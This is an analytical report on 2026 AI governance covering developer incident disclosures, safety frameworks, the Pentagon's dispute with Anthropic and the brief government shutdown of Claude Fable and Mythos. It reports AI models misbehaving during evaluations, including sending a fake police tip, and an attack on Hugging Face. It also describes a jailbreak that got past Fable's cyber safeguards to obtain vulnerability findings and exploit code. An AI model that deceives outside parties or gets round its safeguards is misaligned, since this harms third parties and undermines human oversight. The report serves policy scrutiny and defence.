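The police system marked the model's fake tip as spam, and Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal impact. But Anthropic didn't find the tip, which the model sent on 18 July, until 28 September. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic then cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. The Trump administration said it would now require AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

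### What the disclosures leave out

These incidents can't show how often conditions fail. After finding the fourth one, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, so 481 million is too large a denominator for a failure rate. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million, and the search did not cover most customers' deployments.

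The disclosures are also a poor way to compare companies, because a developer that searches hard will probably find and report more than one that doesn't. A developer that has reported nothing may not have looked. The record of companies' restraint is also incomplete, because they announce the models they hold back but have little reason to announce that they released one over their staff's objections.

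Outside investigators help, but so far they have worked on the developer's terms. The three people who examined the Hugging Face attack, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

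OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could redact anything that wasn't public, although the investigators say they noted every important redaction. The investigation covered neither the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure nor the company's planned fixes. The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

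According to The Decoder, METR would like fuller investigations into whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. These could take weeks or months. Anthropic has moved some way towards this. Its agreement with METR lasts eight weeks, can be extended, and lets employees share confidential information. By late November, Anthropic had also given several outside evaluators employee-like access to its models.

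### Rules that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published rules about which model capabilities require which safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI may not deploy a model with High capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

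The same version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to hold back a model that it couldn't make safe enough, whatever other developers did. Version 3 withdrew that commitment for cases where competitors are pressing ahead, but kept it for when Anthropic leads the field. Otherwise, the company plans at least to match competitors' strong safeguards. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others trained and released models without strong protections.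 Version 3 also replaced fixed safety levels with a requirement to analyse and argue each case.

Defenders of flexible policies say that a rigid rule can make a company keep a safeguard that no longer helps. They have a point, because Fable's conditions quickly went out of date. Critics reply that vaguer rules make it easier for a company to rationalize a release.

The argument that a developer may relax its safety conditions because its rivals are less careful is much stronger for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, one developer's refusal to provide it may protect few people. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, a second careless developer adds another chance of disaster, so the first one's carelessness doesn't excuse it.

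New laws and the summer's accidents then pushed the companies to adopt stricter practices. In May OpenAI (2026) published a second framework explaining how its practices meet California and EU requirements, and kept the first as its foundation. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some frontier training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened safeguards and prepared another version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

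OpenAI decided that its GPT-6 Astra models might have reached the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity, so it kept many Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems. It restarted the large training run on 28 August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and limited its strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The written rule slowed OpenAI down, but OpenAI itself decided when it had met the rule.

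### Commercial pressure and the staff who see the tests

Developers have good information about their models and a financial reason to reach convenient conclusions. In August, OpenAI paused some work on Astra days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The companies had different models and incidents, so their disagreement doesn't prove that money influenced either decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify.

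Amodei acknowledges that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also spread good practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also objects that the same strategy makes everyone race towards more powerful AI.

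Anthropic's waiting period gives a rough idea of how much a company will restrict itself when its competitors don't have to. Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic itself will try 14 days. A law that applied to every developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting longer.

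Some of the strongest doubts come from inside the companies. More than two dozen sources told Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and pointed to its delay in pre-training.

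The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these views are. But it suggests that a developer's local decision-makers may disagree. The researchers who see the tests may want to stop while the executives who answer to shareholders want to continue. A government that took over could side with the researchers, or it could put its own pressure on them.

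Some employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would prevent outsiders from misusing them, but it wouldn't prevent accidents like the Hugging Face attack.

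## The Pentagon's demand to remove two limits on military use

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two conditions on the military use of Claude, its family of AI models. This is the clearest attempt so far by a government to make a frontier developer loosen its safety conditions, and two lawsuits have made much of the private correspondence public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in that order, but a second court has since ruled for the Pentagon.

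### From a contract term to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial terms. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. At first, the Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

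That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the demand general policy in a memorandum on AI strategy, which told officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract through which the department buys AI services. After that, it mattered much less whether Anthropic's limits suited a particular deployment.

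Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk implied that it was a danger to national security, while compelling it to supply Claude implied that it was essential to national security.

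Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. The only analysis behind it was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote after the president and Hegseth had announced their decisions. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

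### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, which A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* compares. One concerns suppliers to national security systems. The other, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains, covers much more of the department's technology, including software that contractors use while carrying out a contract. Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court.

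On 26 March Lin blocked the narrower designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the broader designation while it considered whether that designation was lawful. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of managing the department's AI purchases "during an active military conflict". The United States was then at war with Iran.

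Lin issued her final judgment on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the narrower statute didn't apply, because it deals with sabotage by an adversary. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes Michael's reply that Anthropic was still a designated risk. He was correct, because the other designation remained in force.

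On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation two to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the broader statute covers the risk that any person may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive, and that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. He also rejected the retaliation claim, because he thought the contract dispute had caused the ban. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor that openly enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked.

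On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported the government's opposition on 18 November in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but not out of the rest of the federal government.

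### Claude on a classified network

The two courts described Anthropic's limits differently. Lin called them purely contractual and found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The D.C. Circuit majority emphasised restrictions inside the model. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that Anthropic, by its own admission, "encodes restrictions into Claude". A deployment can have both contractual and built-in limits, which behave very differently once a model is on a government network. The comparison below follows the undisputed facts in Lin's order, except for Anthropic's power to suspend commercial customers, which is based on the company's ordinary practice.

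| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably | Also present, in models tailored to government work |
| Safeguards during use | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene |
| Anthropic's view of use | Can see signs of misuse | Cannot see the prompts or the risk scores |
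| Usage policy | A contract, backed by detection | A contract only |
| Switching off | Anthropic can suspend a customer | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model |

The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version before approving it. Anthropic answers their questions but neither runs nor supervises the tests. Once approved, the model stays the same until someone replaces it.

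Michael claimed nearly the opposite in his memorandum, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the model could degrade as the company introduced new data. In court the government stopped defending the claim about remote interference. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its moral judgements into a future model before delivering it. That is at least possible, because testers can't try every prompt. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its remaining objection was that it distrusted the company.

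Anthropic would probably not have known if soldiers or intelligence officers had broken either limit on a classified network. When it investigated its own hacking tests, it could search old transcripts for break-ins, but it can't search prompts it isn't allowed to see. Only the government could find such a breach, and its investigators might work for the same department as the people who broke the limit.

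Refusals trained into the weights are harder to get around. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to provide a suitable version, and there is no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the result. Unlike a health agency, a military unit in the middle of an operation might not be able to wait for that kind of fix. Anthropic can't alter an installed model, which protects the Pentagon from interference but also means that nobody can quickly correct an unwanted refusal.

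### Who should settle lawful military use

The government's best argument is about who should have the authority to limit military use. Congress and the courts set limits on military force and surveillance, and voters can remove the officials who act within them, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Many military systems also combine products from several companies. If each company added its own restrictions, a commander would have to remember a different set for every component.

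Thayer (2026) makes the practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that took the government's side. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

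As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If dozens of drones were approaching a ship and only a weapon that fires without waiting for a person could stop them all, a phone call to a company in San Francisco would be an absurd safeguard. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but that doesn't really answer the objection, because the ship's captain would need an exception to that policy.

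Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned, in a conversation with a software supplier, Claude's use in a military operation. This complaint seems less serious, because Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop it.

Anthropic agreed that military decisions belong to the government. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He argued that the weapons limit was needed because Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave. In an email on 15 January, he told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how the models behave and fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing the department's operational expertise.

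Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Suppose an agency can legally buy location records covering millions of phones. It might have only enough analysts to study a few hundred people, but a capable model could work out where everyone in the records sleeps, worships and meets their friends, and flag anyone who attends a protest. A contract that permits every lawful use could permit this, even if no legislature had ever voted for it.

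The principle that elected authorities should decide gives the Pentagon a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, which Lin said it could do. The principle is a much weaker reason for trying to cut the company off from civilian agencies and from contractors' private business, since an agency that regulates housing finance, for example, does not conduct military operations.

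### Reliability and values

The limit on autonomous weapons rests mostly on a claim about reliability, which tests can support or refute. Anthropic and the military each have part of the knowledge needed for those tests. Anthropic knows how its models tend to fail, but can't see what happens on a classified network. The military knows the weapons, the targets and the points at which a person could intervene. In this dispute the Pentagon was both the central authority and the customer running the deployment, but it was still distant from the model.

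Michael's mistake about remote control shows why that matters. Anthropic learned the facts behind the designation only after it sued, and Lin thought the company could easily have corrected the mistake if officials had asked. Both sides could have tested Claude on a particular weapon in realistic conditions and agreed on an error rate at which the limit would end. A limit based on the model's unreliability should end when the model becomes reliable enough, perhaps sooner for a weapon that shoots down missiles than for one that targets people.

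Tests can't settle how much surveillance of citizens is acceptable. Anthropic's engineers have no special authority on that question, which is a point in the government's favour. But the people being watched have no part in the deployment, and the agency that wants to watch them isn't neutral. Congress is further from the details than Anthropic or the Pentagon, which is mostly an advantage here because it can consider people who will never use the system and isn't trying to solve a particular case. The contract still needs terms on surveillance before Congress acts. Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use in the meantime, while the Pentagon wanted to allow whatever existing law didn't forbid.

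The limit on autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability and the limit on surveillance is mainly about values, but the two concerns overlap. Amodei also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a reliability problem. His January 2026 essay treated surveillance and autonomous weapons together, as possible routes to "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Anthropic might therefore still object to autonomous weapons to some degree even if Claude passed every test.

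### The suppliers that replaced Claude

The Pentagon never got Anthropic to remove the limits, but it avoided them in its own work by switching suppliers. It made agreements with eight companies in May. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Claude by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He expected to finish the move by the end of the month.

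Michael also said that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any developer can fall behind. He has a point. Having several suppliers also answers part of his argument about vetoes, because the military can cope with one company's refusal if another's model is ready. However, it also means that no single developer can keep a condition in force across the military.

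OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In July it published principles under which its contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As written, that list of limits is longer than Anthropic's. It is puzzling that the Pentagon accepted them so soon after declaring that every AI contract must allow any lawful use.

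One possible explanation is that OpenAI's limits forbid only what the department already considers unlawful or against its own policy. Another is that the department decides what the limits mean. If an officer has ten seconds to approve a weapon's list of 50 targets, a developer might consider the weapon autonomous while the military considers it supervised. In a memo to his staff that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his opinion isn't strong evidence. OpenAI states in its principles that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

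Michael has also added to the uses he says Anthropic refuses. In a television interview on 20 November, reported in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. According to the court record, however, Anthropic had given up every restriction for the Pentagon except the two limits.

### How far officials were willing to go

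The government had accepted both limits for about two years and had no specific reason to believe Anthropic had ever tried to interfere with an operation. Its officials still threatened to compel the company and then tried to isolate it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted it in alarm. Government lawyers later retreated from Hegseth's announcement, telling Lin that contractors could go on using Claude for non-military work, according to Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

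Anthropic, which went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, could afford to hold out. A smaller developer that relied on government contracts might have given in before a judge heard the case. Other companies have now seen what can happen to a developer that refuses, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

The D.C. Circuit also accepted Hegseth's reason for excluding Claude from the whole department at once. Reviewing its uses system by system would have been slow, expensive and uncertain, so he could choose a "clean break". Such a review is how officials would learn that Claude was unsuitable for a weapon but harmless for translating manuals. The court held only that skipping the review was legal, not that it was wise, but a future official in a hurry may give that distinction little weight.

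Officials made exceptions when they strongly wanted a model. In April, while the broader designation was still in force, the White House was discussing Mythos with Anthropic, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying it. The Pentagon also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. These exceptions are hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage its own products, though a military at war may reasonably keep using a tool it distrusts until a replacement is ready.

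Anthropic could refuse throughout the dispute because it owned the weights, decided what to train and could sue the government. The Pentagon could buy from a rival instead of forcing Anthropic to comply. A government that owned the developer could order its staff to train a version without the refusals, and no outside company would be there to object to the contract. But it would also have the developer's test results and safety researchers. Hegseth had little opportunity to consult those researchers through a contract negotiation and a three-day ultimatum. Better information might have changed his mind about autonomous weapons, but it is less likely to have changed his view of who should decide about surveillance.

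## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to loosen two conditions, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable is the public version, and Mythos is a version with fewer safeguards for vetted partners. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it took both models offline for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July with a new safeguard.

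Anonymous officials and people close to Anthropic are the only sources for much of what happened in private, and they disagree about who refused to cooperate.

### Officials' doubts before the release

On 2 June, ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to need special attention. Developers of those models could let the government examine them for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. Participation was voluntary, and agencies had 60 days to work out the details. The process didn't exist yet when Anthropic released Fable a week after the signing.

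Officials were already worried about who had access to Mythos. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, a reprint of a Washington Post article, reports that they had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later disclosed about 50 more that already had access. The officials said Anthropic took days to name the additional organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA wanted export controls at that point, but others in the administration urged caution. A person close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off the Korean firm and had never withheld its name.

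### Three days online

Fable went on sale on 9 June. The administration and the UK AI Security Institute had reviewed it, and Anthropic says the government approved the release. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and competes with it, then found a jailbreak that got past some of Fable's cyber safeguards.

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent that every company's frontier models worried him, but the order that followed applied only to Anthropic's.

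An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies had contacted officials by then.

Dario Amodei joined three calls with senior officials that day. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that he defended the safeguards and argued that this jailbreak was much less dangerous than one that would unlock everything. The officials had shown Amazon's findings to the NSA and felt they had proof. They urged him to withdraw the model and fix it with the government's help. Amodei asked for more time and information but didn't agree to withdraw the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad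 decision".

The letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and News Times (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but Anthropic said he gave no specific details.

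The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, though its other models stayed online.

### Conflicting accounts of the Friday calls

The two sides' accounts come mostly from Politico's article and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The accounts conflict on nearly every point that would show who was to blame.

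| Question | Officials' account | Account from Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Should Anthropic have released Fable? | It knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | It told the government in advance, and the government approved |
| When did officials first threaten export controls? | A couple of weeks earlier, over access to Mythos | On 12 June |
| Did officials ask before they ordered? | They spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them | They set a 90-minute deadline and didn't explain the threat |
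| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Its first position was that the problem wasn't real and it would do nothing | It never refused to resolve the problem |

Some of these claims are compatible. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30, but the letter came almost three hours after that. That left time for hours of pleading, even if the conversation began with an ultimatum. Amodei could also have been willing to fix the safeguard but unwilling to take Fable offline while he did it.

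The administration had a reasonable case for a pause. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities, and White House officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of his technology to those of a nuclear bomb. Then one of his largest investors reported a flaw in the safeguards that kept the public from using those abilities, and he wouldn't take the model down. Officials couldn't be sure in one afternoon that the flaw was harmless. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort". David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that the administration had acted reluctantly, wanted Fable back on sale as soon as possible, and wasn't continuing the Pentagon's dispute.

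Anthropic's complaint that the government gave it only verbal evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Amazon had already told the company about the jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. But reading the report would not tell Anthropic which part had alarmed the NSA, and officials were asking it to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

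### A nationality rule for a faulty safeguard

The jailbreak was a fault in Fable's safeguards that an American criminal could exploit as easily as a foreign one. The order stopped it only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality and so couldn't carry out the order as written. If Anthropic had been able to check, it could have obeyed the order while leaving the fault in place for every American user. An extortion gang in Ohio would still have had the model after a hospital in Britain lost it.

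Officials used export controls because no American law let them order a developer to improve a classifier. Their authority to use those controls was also doubtful, since it is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied, and the controls ended before a court could rule on them.

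The order suited Mythos better than Fable. Anthropic had already lifted Mythos's cyber safeguards for its partners, so a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards did not affect Mythos. The main protection for Mythos was the choice of partners, which officials thought Anthropic had handled badly. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the controls were partly a response to suspicions of access by a China-linked group. Restricting who may use Mythos at least addresses that concern, although banning every foreigner also excluded allied companies and foreign engineers at approved American companies.

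Amazon's researchers had used the jailbreak to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, removing Fable would not have stopped an attacker from repeating what Amazon did, because Opus 4.8 and the others were still on sale.

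Those results come from a company that badly wanted its product back. But Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what was in it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking officials to lift the restrictions, though it isn't clear how many signers had seen the report.

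The NSA's assessment has never become public, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's. Officials had good reason to take even a harmless jailbreak seriously, because someone who gets past a classifier once may learn how to get further. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a national security threat because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. On that view, the abilities behind the safeguards mattered more than the answers Amazon got. But Anthropic says the jailbreak worked only on probably harmless requests that Fable blocks as a safety margin.

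The government's own testers seem to have generally agreed with Anthropic about the safeguards. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old safeguards and their replacements, and Anthropic says they considered both extraordinarily strong. CAISI hasn't confirmed this publicly. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations a few days after the executive order. The testers' view makes a worldwide ban harder to explain, but it doesn't prove the other officials wrong, because safeguards that are strong overall can still have a hole worth fixing.

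### From a ban to a new classifier

Anthropic's technical staff met officials by video over the weekend and reached Washington on Sunday night. An official complained that the administration had asked for them on Friday morning. On Monday, 15 June, they met CAISI researchers and others at the Commerce Department, but the talks ended with the controls still in place, according to Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

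Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those, so Anthropic couldn't have met that condition. By Thursday the two sides were discussing how to judge which jailbreaks are dangerous enough to matter, a problem they could make progress on.

Four House members from both parties also pressed Lutnick on what evidence he had and whether other models had the same capability. They also asked who in the administration could restore access, and by what criteria (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

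President Trump seemed to have made up his mind before the technical work was finished. On 19 June, while both models were still offline, an interviewer asked him whether Anthropic was a threat to national security, and he replied, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe". Business Pundit's *Last week Anthropic was a national security threat* notes that he had just met Amodei at the G7 summit in France and found him "nice" and "smart". It concludes that companies' access to the market now depends on their relationship with the president. That may be too strong, since it took another week of daily talks before any customer got a model back.

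On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Reddie (2026) noted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Officials now based access on a user's employer rather than nationality, which is much closer to Anthropic's original condition. The decision also meant that the model with fewer safeguards returned before the one with more, which is sensible when the users are vetted.

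Meanwhile Anthropic, working with the government, trained a new classifier for Fable. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also produces more false alarms, so programmers have more harmless coding and debugging requests refused.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Fable returned the next day for users worldwide, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for Mythos's international partners.

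The government had replaced a detailed condition, which blocked particular requests, with a ban based on citizenship. About two weeks of joint technical work then produced a condition more detailed than the original. Officials could argue that the ban led to this result. By their account, Anthropic had dismissed the problem until they acted, and afterwards it built the classifier and set up a team to watch around the clock for reports of serious jailbreaks.

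The shutdown may still have been unnecessary. Anthropic could probably have trained the same classifier with Fable online and meanwhile sent a wider range of cyber requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did with blocked ones. That would have inconvenienced some programmers for a couple of weeks without taking the model away from everyone else. There is no sign that either side proposed this that Friday. To do so, officials would have needed to know how the safeguards worked, and Anthropic would have needed to treat the report as urgent.

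Much of what the jailbreak unlocked later became an ordinary feature, when Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities.

The ban hurt defenders as well as Anthropic. Partners that had been using Mythos 5 to find holes in their own software lost access to it for at least two weeks. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such unpredictable policy does not help security. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, criticized the ban more bluntly to the Washington Post: "There was a speeding ticket, and they gave Fable the death penalty."

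### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic and the officials had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. When it restored Fable, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker models.
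- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little human effort it takes to turn it into a real attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

Judging by Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on capability gain. With a scale like this on 12 June, the two sides could have run the same tasks on Opus 4.8 and compared the answers. That would have been more useful than arguing about whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously.

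But a developer has an interest in low scores, and the proposal as announced didn't settle who decides when the developer and the government disagree. Anthropic promises to immediately start work on a fix for the most severe class. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, and a government would want to act well before that.

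### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Before Fable was back, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back an unreleased model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

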